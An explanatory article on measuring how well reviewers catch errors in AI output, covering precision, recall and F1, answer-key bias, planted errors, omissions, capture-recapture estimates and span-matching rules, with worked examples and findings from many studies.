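# Scoring human review of AI outputs: precision, recall and how to average them

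## What do precision and recall measure when a person reviews AI output?

Organisations often ask a person to check AI-written reports, program code, translations or clinical notes before anyone relies on them. The reviewer flags whatever looks wrong, such as a false figure, a mistranslated clause or a drug that the patient never took. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that point to real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the reviewer flagged. Both measures come from information retrieval, where researchers use them to compare the documents that a search returned with those it should have returned.

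*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Langer, Lazar and Baum quote, oversight of high-risk systems aims "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A reviewer who reads every page and notices nothing has no such impact, which is why Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably. Precision and recall are ways to measure how well a reviewer does this.

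Precision and recall measure the reviewer's performance, not the AI's. If an AI-written report contains ten errors and the reviewer finds five of them, the reviewer's recall is 50%. The reviewer's performance is easy to confuse with the AI's, because a low count of reported errors can come from a good AI or from a careless review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI companies automate their own research, would have companies record whether a person reviewed each AI output, what defects it had, and whether those defects were found during review, after review or only once the output was in use. These records would help distinguish a good AI from a careless review, because a defect found only after a review is one that the reviewer missed.

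### From flags to scores

An item is one AI output under review, such as a report, a code change or a translated segment. A flag is the reviewer's claim that an item contains a particular error, which can be an omission, such as an allergy left out of a clinical note. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinical documentation, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to find, since the reviewer has to recognise what is not there.

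To score the flags, someone needs an answer key, the list of errors that the scorer treats as truly present (where such a list comes from is a difficult question in itself). The scorer compares the flags with the key. An error that the reviewer flagged is a hit, an error that the reviewer did not flag is a miss, and a flag that matches no error in the key is a false flag. The scores follow from these counts:

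precision = hits ÷ (hits + false flags)

recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into a single number and weighs them equally. It is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A reviewer with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give a misleadingly high 0.55.

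The same formulas work whether the reviewer is a person or a program. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses these definitions of precision and recall for an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published papers, and *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same F1 formula to the comments of AI peer reviewers. The results of such studies don't carry over to human reviewers, because a program and a person may miss quite different things.

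From here on, we use an invented example in which two people, A and B, review the same five AI-written reports. The reports contain 10, 2, 1, 0 and 0 errors.

| Report | Errors in the answer key | A: hits | A: false flags | B: hits | B: false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
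| Total | 13 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Reviewer A raised 12 flags, of which 8 were correct, so A's precision is 8/12, or 0.67. The key lists 13 errors, so A's recall is 8/13, or 0.62, and A's F1 is 0.64. Reviewer B raised 5 flags, all correct, so B's precision is 1.00, but B's recall is 5/13, or 0.38, and B's F1 is 0.56.

B wastes no one's time with false flags but leaves eight errors in the reports that are sent out. A leaves five errors and raises four false flags that someone has to look into. A has the higher F1, but F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and an organisation for which false flags are a serious problem could reasonably prefer B. A's lead also depends on pooling the counts from all five reports, which lets the first report, with ten of the thirteen errors, dominate the recall figures. Calculating the scores for each report and then averaging them gives a different result.

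### Why plain accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that the reviewer got right, can be misleading because AI output is usually sound. It counts sound passages left alone as well as errors flagged, so a reviewer can score highly without finding any errors. In *What's Going On With Me*, a study in which GPT-4 turned hospital discharge letters into letters that patients could follow, 31 of 860 sentences were medically incorrect. If we treat the other 829 as sound, a reviewer who approved every sentence without reading any would have an accuracy of 96.4%.

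Now suppose that a second reviewer reads the letters, catches 20 of the 31 errors and wrongly flags 20 sound sentences. The 11 missed errors and 20 false flags add up to 31 mistakes, so this reviewer's accuracy is also 96.4%. But the second reviewer has a recall of 0.65, compared with 0 for the reviewer who read nothing. The second reviewer's precision is 0.50.

Accuracy has a further problem when the output is a long text. Nobody can list every place where a report could have gone wrong but didn't, so the number of sound passages the reviewer left alone depends on how the scorer divides the text. If the scorer splits each of those 860 sentences in two, and each error falls in one half, the accuracy of the reviewer who read nothing rises to 98.2%. Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither formula uses the number of sound passages left alone.

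Even where errors are common, accuracy can hide what happened. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. In fact the researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and they scored each person on seven of them, four wrong and three right. They reported accuracy together with the share of wrong figures that people accepted, which is one minus recall, and the share of right figures that people rejected, which is the false-alarm rate. Some participants, whom the researchers chose at random, had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These people rejected fewer figures overall. They let more wrong figures through and also rejected fewer right ones, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would have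 concluded that the extra step improved the review, when recall had gone down. (The small gain in accuracy disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of the participants. The drop in rejections did not.)

### Scoring whole items or single errors

So far the example has used error-level scoring, which counts single errors. Item-level scoring counts only whether the reviewer flagged a report at all. A flawed report is a hit if the reviewer flagged anything in it, and a clean item, which is a report with no errors in the key, is a false flag if the reviewer flagged anything in it.

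Scoring by report or by error changes which reviewer gets the higher F1. Reviewer A flagged all three flawed reports and one of the two clean ones, for an item-level precision of 0.75, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.86. Reviewer B flagged only the three flawed reports and scored 1.00 on all three measures. But B missed eight of the thirteen errors and had the lower F1 at the error level.

Item-level scores suit a decision about the whole item. A court that is going to reject a filing, for example, may not much care whether it has one defect or three. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured participants' precision and recall in rejecting debt cases that did not meet the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who has not responded to the claim. Both rose with an AI assistant, precision more than recall. Error-level scores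 are the relevant ones when someone is going to repair an item and then use it, because every error the reviewer leaves unflagged stays in.

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) scored people on the same texts both for detecting an error and for locating it. Its collection holds 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains exactly one error that annotators inserted on purpose. The texts came from medical exam questions and hospital notes rather than from an AI, but the reviewer's task is the same. Two doctors read 569 of them, said whether each contained an error, and if so named the sentence. The first doctor was right about whether there was an error in 80% of texts and about the sentence in 66%. The second was right in 72% and 67%, respectively.

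On the hospital notes alone, the first doctor scored 76% for judging whether a note contained an error and 42% for also locating it. A correct verdict of "no error" counts towards both scores, so the gap consists of notes that the doctor rightly called flawed while pointing to the wrong sentence. An item-level score counts those flags as successes, but they would be close to useless to anyone who then had to fix the note, and possibly worse, since they direct attention to a sentence that was fine.

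Ben Abacha and colleagues also tested AI models, and one result shows why recall should be reported with precision. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, flagged a larger share of the flawed texts than either doctor for every type of error. For errors of diagnosis, it flagged 97%, against 83% and 72% for the doctors. But its overall accuracy was only 67%, lower than either doctor's, because it also reported errors in many texts that had none. A human reviewer can also raise recall by flagging too much, and one who flags every text has a recall of 1.00.

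### Detecting an error and correcting it

A reviewer can be good at flagging errors and poor at correcting them, or the reverse. In the third part of the *MEDEC* task, the doctors wrote a corrected sentence. The first doctor, who was better at telling flawed texts from sound ones, scored 0.45, and the second scored 0.71. Some of that gap probably reflects the scoring, which measures how closely the doctor's wording resembles a reference answer, since the first doctor tended to write longer corrections. The score also handles synonyms badly, so a reviewer who writes "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" can lose marks if the reference answer uses "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division into detection, localization (which sentence contains the error) and correction to test language models on clinical notes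 in English, Arabic and Chinese.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where things go wrong between the two steps when people check actual AI work. In the study, 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of these tasks, for instance by running a test that the code failed. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 of 71 (39%).

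If the researchers had recorded only the fixes, they could not have distinguished the four people who saw the defect but could not repair it from those who never ran a useful test. The two groups need different remedies, because someone who cannot repair the code could hand it to a colleague, but would only think to do so after noticing the defect.

Edits are a poor substitute for flags for a similar reason. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts were flawed. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, but 13 to 15 of the 20 (65% to 75%) failed to address the errors adequately, so some must have edited a draft and left the error in. Counting each edit as a caught error would therefore overstate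 how well they reviewed.

Theories of oversight make the same distinction. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs knowledge of the problem, the power to change what happens, self-control and the right intentions. Recall reflects the overseer's knowledge of the problem but not their power to change what happens.

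*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food assistance payments, with an AI flagging errors and a person correcting them. The AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and the person corrects 80% of those, so 64% of the detectable errors are removed. The same multiplication applies when a person does both steps. If either rate falls to 60%, the share removed falls to 48%. In the simulation with AI-only review, 17 jurisdictions reach the target in either case.

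Sometimes the second step fails completely. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida appeal in which a lawyer told the judges he had noticed invented legal authorities in an AI-written draft, removed them and produced a clean version. By his account, detection had worked, but the court received the uncorrected draft. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal referred him to the Florida Bar.

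## How do we know which errors were there to be found?

Calculating recall requires a complete list of the real errors. Most AI output has no such list, and if one were easy to write, there would be little need for a reviewer. Researchers therefore plant errors themselves, ask a panel of experts, pool the flags of several reviewers, or treat one trusted reviewer's flags as the truth. Each method biases the scores in a particular direction.

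### What a faulty key does to the scores

In the earlier example, reviewers A and B checked five reports for which the answer key lists 13 errors. Four of A's 12 flags matched nothing in the key. Suppose an expert checks those four and finds that two point to real errors missing from the key. Suppose also that the reports contain five more errors, which neither A nor B flagged.

| Answer key | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
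|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original key (13 errors) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| With A's two extra finds (15 errors) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| With the five that both missed (20 errors) | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Gaps in the answer key, the list of known errors, can change a reviewer's scores even when the reviewer's work is the same. They can only lower measured precision, because a flag on an unlisted error counts as false. They can move measured recall either way, depending on whether the reviewer found the unlisted errors. These are usually hard errors that both the key's compilers and the reviewer missed, so measured recall tends to be too high.

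The effect on precision can be large. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six AI models review short programs from public collections that label each program as correct or buggy. When the models had to explain and fix what they found, they rejected 20.3% of the programs labelled correct. But some of those programs were not correct. The code that was supposed to verify one of the collections never ran its tests, and Farrag later found defects in 79 programs that had passed a first audit of the labels. With corrected labels, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs. (Part of the drop comes from differences in which programs counted and how the verdicts were scored.)

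Translation research shows the same pattern. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) scored programs that mark translation errors against human annotations. Some annotators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark and classify every error, and others used Error Span Annotation (ESA), which skips the classification and tends to produce fewer marks. The same programs had an average precision of 21.6% against MQM and 10.2% against ESA, while their average recall was 17.0% against MQM and 20.6% against ESA. Fewer human marks would lower precision because more correct flags would count as false, and would probably raise recall because the errors still marked are likely to be the more obvious ones. The language pairs also differed, so the difference in annotation may not explain the whole gap.

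The choice of annotators can affect the number of errors marked more than the annotation scheme does. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared the marks that different groups had made on the same English-to-German translations. The groups' averages ranged from 0.45 to 3.37 errors per segment, and two groups using the same scheme, MQM, averaged 0.53 and 3.37.

One remedy is to stop counting every unlisted flag as false. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which tests AI code reviewers on known defects in open-source projects, counts correct reports of other defects as "valid suggestions". It also reports the share of comments that were useful separately from the share of known defects the reviewer found. Google's Gemini Code Assist did well on the first measure, with 78.0% of its comments useful, but detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

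An answer key can also list errors that aren't real, and a reviewer who correctly leaves them unflagged loses recall. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested AI models on 120 pairs of hardware designs, each with a correct and a buggy version. In six pairs, the "buggy" version worked properly and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the bugs the models had seemed to miss.

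### Planting errors

A researcher who inserts an error into a text knows it is there and can count how many reviewers find it. Organisations can do the same by slipping test items into live work. Much of the evidence on how well people find inserted errors comes from medical journals, which have tested their peer reviewers this way.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the British Medical Journal (BMJ) to one of two kinds of training or to none. They inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. In the first paper, before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, a recall of 0.29. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

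Other studies that planted errors found similar problems. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 experiment in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another experiment, in which 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a made-up manuscript's results did not support its conclusions.

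The papers in these studies were not AI output. Peer reviewers also don't usually try to list every error, as Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had unknowingly taken part in a BMJ test with eight planted errors. She told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list. They never asked for one. If the researchers counted the errors she didn't list as missed, they understated what she could have found.

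Early stopping probably can't explain all the misses. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not reject a paper had more reason to list everything that needed fixing, yet they found fewer errors than those who rejected it. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

*To Err Is Human*, a study of an AI checker for published AI papers, used planted errors only to estimate recall. To estimate precision, the researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake and checked all 316 flags in those papers by hand. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate recall, they took five papers that members of the team had co-written, made three copies of each and planted six errors in every copy, 90 in total. The checker found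 60.0% of these. It did best on errors in mathematics (66.7%) and worst on wrong cross-references (53.8%).

This division is sensible because checking whether a flag is right doesn't require a complete list of errors. But the two scores come from different papers and different kinds of error, so an F1 calculated from them would be hard to interpret. They can still be used to estimate roughly how many real mistakes the papers contain. Across 2,500 papers, the checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of those flags are right and the checker finds 60.0% of real mistakes, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.600).

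That estimate assumes that real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, and they may well be harder. Mahmud compared the two on 42 hardware designs. Twelve AI models reviewed two versions of each design, one with a bug that an AI had made while writing code and one with a bug planted by changing a single operator in correct code. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is conspicuous, whereas a real bug is embedded in code that an AI generated to look right. Human reviewers may not respond in the same way as these models, but AI text that reads well could plausibly hide errors from them too, in which case planted errors would make recall look too high.

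Some planted errors are impossible to find, which makes a reviewer's recall look worse than it is. If someone changes a result everywhere it appears in a paper, a reader has nothing to compare it with. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, points out that planting studies rarely establish that a reviewer could have detected the errors. The 145 errors Alharbi planted all left contradicting evidence in the manuscript, such as an abstract that claims a 2.5-fold speed-up when the results report 2.25. Two AI reviewers found only 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when the instructions told them to cross-check. Because the errors were detectable, the low recall is due to the reviewers and not to impossible errors in the key.

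A planted error may also not be a real error. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a language model to write errors into research papers and then audited 40 of the errors by hand. They judged 33 to be valid errors, 2 not to be errors and 5 to be ambiguous. A reviewer who correctly left the two non-errors unflagged would have lower recall as a result.

Planting errors measures precision fairly only if the text had no other errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test with 150 errors planted in 30 documents, where every flag that matched none of the 150 counted as false, including flags that correctly identified a defect already in the document. Nguyen and colleagues chose not to assess precision on their planted errors because only an expert could have told a correct flag on an existing error from a false one.

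### Why omissions are especially difficult

An annotator can highlight a wrong dose in a clinical note, but not an allergy that the note leaves out. ESA has a special tag for omissions for this reason. To list a note's omissions, someone has to go back to the consultation and decide which facts belonged in the note. That decision is partly a matter of judgement, because a good note leaves out much of what was said.

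One shortcut is to take a clinician's note of the same consultation as the standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 such notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. All 98 differed materially from their transcripts, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were facts missing from the note.

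Suppose an AI-written note and the clinician's note both omit the same allergy. A reviewer who flags the omission in the AI's note is right, but the scorer would count the flag as false because the clinician's note doesn't mention the allergy either. Fox and colleagues applied a stricter standard in their audit than clinical practice does, and a clinician may have left out some of the facts on purpose, so the audit doesn't show that clinicians made 7 to 11 mistakes per note.

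Fox and colleagues instead built their own answer key from the transcripts. A language model listed the facts in each transcript, and three other models reviewed the list. The researchers then used the list to repair the clinician's note, and removed a single fact from the repaired note to create a known omission. They tested the listing step on consultations they had written themselves, so they knew which facts should be on the list. In the 27 of 30 runs that passed the review, the method recovered 646 of 650 facts.

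Removing a fact from a clinical note was hard because 32.0% of the facts appeared in more than one place. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a real note, and only 71 passed a check by other models. Most of the failures still contained the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally. Discarding them leaves an answer key with too many omissions of facts that the note mentioned only once, so the researchers also included notes from which they had only partly removed a fact. The finished collection has 298 pairs of notes that differ by an omission and 202 that differ by an addition or alteration.

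AI judges did badly on omissions. Fox and colleagues compared the scores that eight designs of AI judge gave to a flawed note and to the same note without the flaw. When the flaw was an addition or alteration, the judges ranked the two notes correctly 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When it was an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. A key compiled from such judges' flags would probably lack many omissions, and human reviewers who found them would be marked down for it. People don't seem to have this weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians who checked AI-drafted patient messages in the simulation mentioned earlier caught omissions about as often as other errors.

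### Using reviewers' flags as the key

If nobody planted the errors, the answer key has to come from someone's flags. Relying on one expert is cheap but risky. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed the errors a colleague had marked in a translation and could delete, change or add marks. On average, the second translator deleted 21% to 25% of the marks, depending on the language pair, and added new ones equal to 55% to 59% of the original number. When translators reviewed their own earlier marks, they deleted 10% to 11% and added 30% to 41%.

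Suppose the first translator marks 100 errors, and the second deletes 25 of them and adds 59. If we take the first list as the key, the second translator has a precision of 0.56 (75 of 134 flags) and a recall of 0.75. The first translator gets the same two scores swapped, a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.56, if we use the second list as the key instead. We can't tell from either result which translator is the better reviewer.

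Perrella and colleagues scored human annotators against one another on four sets of translations, giving partial credit for marks that partly overlapped. The annotators' F1 scores ranged from 28% to 44%. A reviewer with an F1 of 40% against one expert's flags may therefore be doing about as well as a second expert would.

Asking people whether existing flags are right has a drawback too, because they accept some that are wrong. Riley and colleagues added fake error marks at random places where none of three translators had found anything. The translators who reviewed the marks left 13% of the fakes unchanged in Chinese-to-English texts and 25% in English-to-German texts. A few translators were responsible for much of this, including one who left 79% unchanged. *To Err Is Human* could have the same problem, because its researchers checked the AI's existing flags. If they accepted a quarter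 of the false flags and all of the true ones, the AI's real precision was about 78% rather than 83%.

A panel of experts reduces the dependence on one person, but the result depends on who is on the panel and how much agreement it requires. In *Assessment of radiologist performance*, four radiologists independently marked lung nodules on 25 CT scans. Answer keys built from different combinations of two or three of them contained between 15 and 89 "true" nodules. Depending on the type of key, other radiologists' average recall ranged from 51.0% to 83.2%, and their average number of false flags ranged from 0.33 to 1.39 per scan.

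Requiring all the panellists to agree produces a short answer key of mostly conspicuous errors, which raises recall and lowers precision. Accepting anything that any panellist marked does the reverse. A compromise is to leave the doubtful cases out of the score. In *Validation of a deep learning computer aided system*, a study of software that detects lung nodules, nodules marked by only one expert reader counted neither as hits nor as false flags.

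Experts can also build a key by pooling the flags of the reviewers under test and checking them. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* used a version of this method. One expert made a first list of nodules, and a second revised it with access to the findings of the two radiologists and two AI systems being scored. With a pooled key, reviewers get credit for true findings that the experts would have overlooked. But the key still omits errors that everyone missed, so everyone's measured recall is too high.

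The size of this bias is usually unknown, but researchers can measure it by planting errors. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the best AI model found 71.6% of the planted errors, and six models together found 83.3%. If the answer key had included only the errors those six models found, the best model's recall would have appeared to be 86%.

It also matters whose findings are pooled. Nguyen and colleagues also compared human reviews of 70 conference papers with those of three AI systems, and found that people and AI commented on largely different paragraphs. On average, both commented on the same 7.2 paragraphs per paper, only people on another 9.0 and only the AI systems on another 14.7. The AI systems' precision would be about 33% if the human comments were used as the key, and the human reviewers' precision would be about 44% if the AI comments were used. Both figures would be misleading,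 because people commented more on matters such as novelty and the AI systems more on technical details. The comparisons also don't establish which comments were correct.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

If two reviewers work separately, we can estimate how many errors both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a researcher catches some, marks and releases them, then checks what share of a second catch is marked.

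Suppose that one reviewer finds 20 real errors, another finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 10 of the second reviewer's 15 errors, or two-thirds. If those 15 are a fair sample of all the errors, then the first reviewer found about two-thirds of all the errors, and there are about 30:

total errors ≈ (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) ÷ errors found by both = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

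The first reviewer's recall is therefore about 0.67 and the second's is 0.50. Together they found 25 different errors, so about five remain.

With so few errors, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had shared 8 errors instead of 10, the first reviewer's estimated recall would be 0.53, and if they had shared 12, it would be 0.80. Someone also has to check that the flags are real errors before calculating the estimate. If three of the second reviewer's 15 flags were false and the 10 shared ones were real, the first reviewer's estimated recall should be 10/12, or 0.83.

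A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the reviewers find errors independently. Suppose the reports contain another 15 errors that neither reviewer could have found, because both lacked the necessary source document. The total is then 45, and the first reviewer's true recall is 20/45, or 0.44. But the two lists are unchanged, so the formula still gives a total of 30 and a recall of 0.67. Shared blind spots make the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high. The same happens, to a lesser degree, when both reviewers find the obvious errors and tend to overlook the subtle ones.

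The six AI models in the test by Nguyen and colleagues tended to miss the same planted errors. Each model found between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. If the models had missed errors independently, all six would have missed only 0.7% of them, but they all missed 16.7%. The models may share weaknesses. Faulty planting could also explain some of the overlap, since 7 of the 40 planted errors in the audit were ambiguous or were not errors.

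Reviewers with different specialities can bias the estimate in the other direction. If a clinician mostly finds wrong diagnoses and a pharmacist mostly finds wrong doses, their lists will overlap little. If the clinician finds 20 errors and the pharmacist finds 15, with only 5 in common, the formula gives a total of 60 errors and a recall of 0.33 for the clinician, which may be far too low. Applying the formula separately to diagnoses and doses reduces this bias if both reviewers find enough errors of each type.

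## When does a flag count as having found an error?

Suppose the answer key for a translated leaflet marks "500 mg" as an error, and the reviewer highlights the whole sentence, "Take 500 mg twice a day." The scorer needs a matching rule to decide whether that flag is a hit. If the rule requires identical boundaries, the flag counts as a false positive and the error as missed. This lowers both precision and recall, even though the reviewer may have seen exactly what was wrong.

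### Rules for highlighted text

Much of the research on matching rules comes from translation, where annotators highlight each error in the text. Perrella and colleagues compare three rules. Under exact match, a flag is a hit only if it starts and ends at the same characters as an error. Under any overlap, one shared character is enough. The third rule also accepts any overlap but gives partial credit:

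precision credit = shared characters ÷ characters in the flag

recall credit = shared characters ÷ characters in the error

precision = sum of precision credits ÷ number of flags

recall = sum of recall credits ÷ number of errors

A flag that is too long therefore lowers precision, and one that is too short lowers recall. The last two formulas also work for exact match and any overlap, where every matched pair has a credit of 1.

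In their example, a reviewer flags "The quick" and "fox" in the translation "The quick brown fox jumps". The key lists two errors, "fox" and another that overlaps "The quick" but has different boundaries. The partial-credit score depends on those boundaries. If the error is "quick", it covers 5 of the 9 characters in "The quick" (counting the space), so that flag gets a precision credit of 0.56 and a recall credit of 1.

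| Matching rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial credit, if the error is "quick" | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Partial credit, if the error is "quick brown" | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

A scorer can also set a minimum overlap. *HiMATE* (2025), which describes a system for evaluating translations, gives an example in which the shared words must make up at least 50% of both the flag and the error. The error is "go back to the lab" and the flag is "back to the lab tomorrow". Each has five words and they share four, so the overlap is 80% both ways and the flag is a hit. (The paper gives 75% and 60%, apparently from a miscount.) The highlighted sentence in the leaflet would fail this test because only two of its six words are in the error.

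Requiring a minimum overlap between a flag and the answer key can make a difference in highlighting habits look like a failure to notice errors. In *What Counts as a Mistake?*, Al Mdfaa, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2026) tested six AI-written programs that look for mistakes and repetitions in transcripts of Quran recitation. Together, the programs had 972 chances to match a passage in the answer key and failed 97 times. In 95 of those 97 cases, the program had flagged part of the passage, but too little of it to count. The most common reason was that when someone repeated or corrected a phrase, the key marked both attempts, whereas the programs marked only the extra words. Human reviewers could lose points in the same way if nobody tells them how much to highlight.

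Omissions need their own rule because there is no text for a flag to overlap. Al Mdfaa and colleagues treat an omission as a gap between two words and accept a flag that points to that gap or to a position one word away.

### Duplicate flags and flags that cover several errors

Perrella and colleagues use one-to-one matching, in which each flag can match at most one error and each error at most one flag. If several pairings are possible, they choose the one with the highest F1. Suppose the key for the fox sentence lists three errors, "The", "quick" and "fox", and the reviewer's two flags are the same as before. The flag "The quick" matches "quick", so "The" is a miss and recall is 0.67.

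Other scorers would count both errors as found. The organisers of contests at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, used a rule in 2019 and 2020 that would give this reviewer a recall of 1.00. Perrella and colleagues accept that neither approach is always better. One-to-one matching makes sense if the number of errors matters, for example because it determines a translation's quality score. If an editor will rewrite the flagged passage anyway, one flag for two neighbouring errors may be enough.

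Dropping the pairing of flags with errors altogether is riskier. From 2023 to 2025, WMT contests compared the characters the program highlighted with those the annotators highlighted. If the annotators had marked three words as errors, "The", "quick" and "fox", a reviewer who flagged each letter separately would get a perfect score despite reporting 11 errors instead of three.

One-to-one matching also counts duplicate flags as false. In our earlier example, reviewer A raised 12 flags, of which 8 were hits. If two of the other four only repeated errors A had already flagged, A's precision is 0.67 when the repeats count as false, but 0.80 when the scorer merges them first. Merging seems fairer to a reviewer who mentions the same wrong figure on two pages, since the second mention wastes little time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* credits each planted error only once per review, which at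 least prevents duplicates from inflating recall.

Merging takes some judgement, because two flags on the same words may concern different errors. *JuICE* (2026) is a collection of cultural and linguistic errors that native speakers and AI models found in AI-written stories, ideas and advice. *JuICE* used a language model to merge overlapping marks only when the marks and their explanations described the same problem. A manual check of 50 pairs found no mistakes.

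### Long flags and long errors

Perrella and colleagues tested the rules by deliberately making flags worse. They took the errors that four AI models had flagged in translations and added more and more characters to both ends of each flag. The flags still covered the same places but located the errors less precisely, so a good scoring rule should have given them lower scores. Partial credit did. Exact match collapsed to nearly zero after even a small extension. Under any overlap the scores rose, because a longer flag is more likely to touch an error. (They also tested what happens when flags are deleted, which matters for averaging.)

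Counting an error as found whenever a flag overlaps it at all favours reviewers who highlight more text. If two reviewers notice the same problems, but one highlights single words and the other highlights whole sentences, the second will probably score higher, because some of those sentences will contain errors that neither noticed.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) use a main rule that counts a flag if it overlaps a marked error at all, because they care more about whether a reviewer found the place than about its exact boundaries. They had three professional linguists independently mark errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, then scored the third linguist's marks against those of each of the other two. They scored AI models against the same two linguists. They repeated the scoring with partial credit and with matching by meaning, where GPT-5.4 judged whether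 two marks described the same error.

| Matching rule | F1 of the third linguist | F1 of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 45.5% | 47.3% |
| Partial credit | about 40% | 36.8% |
| Same meaning | 53.1% | 54.1% |

The marks are the same in every row, but the AI model is slightly ahead under two rules and behind under the third. Its marks tended to extend beyond the linguists' marks, so partial credit cut its precision from 46.9% to 30.6% but barely changed its recall. Whether an AI reviewer seems as good as an expert, or one human reviewer seems better than another, can depend on which rule is used.

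Counting characters across the whole text, as the WMT contests did, also has the drawback of giving long errors more weight. Suppose a translation has two errors, a mistranslated clause of 45 characters and a wrong dose, "50 mg", of 5 characters. A reviewer who finds only the clause has a recall of 0.90, and one who finds only the dose has a recall of 0.10, even though the wrong dose is probably the more serious error. The partial-credit rule avoids this by calculating credit for each pair before averaging, so both reviewers have a recall of 0.50. If some errors matter more than others, the scorer can weight them by severity, since length is a poor measure of it.

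The choice of matching rule can greatly change a ranking. Perrella and colleagues compared 13 programs that mark translation errors, and the one that ranked first under exact match ranked twelfth under the character-counting rule from WMT 2025.

### How closely experts agree

In the comparison of professional annotators mentioned earlier, Perrella and colleagues used one of three sets of human marks as the key and scored the other two against it, giving partial credit. They also scored several AI models against the same key.

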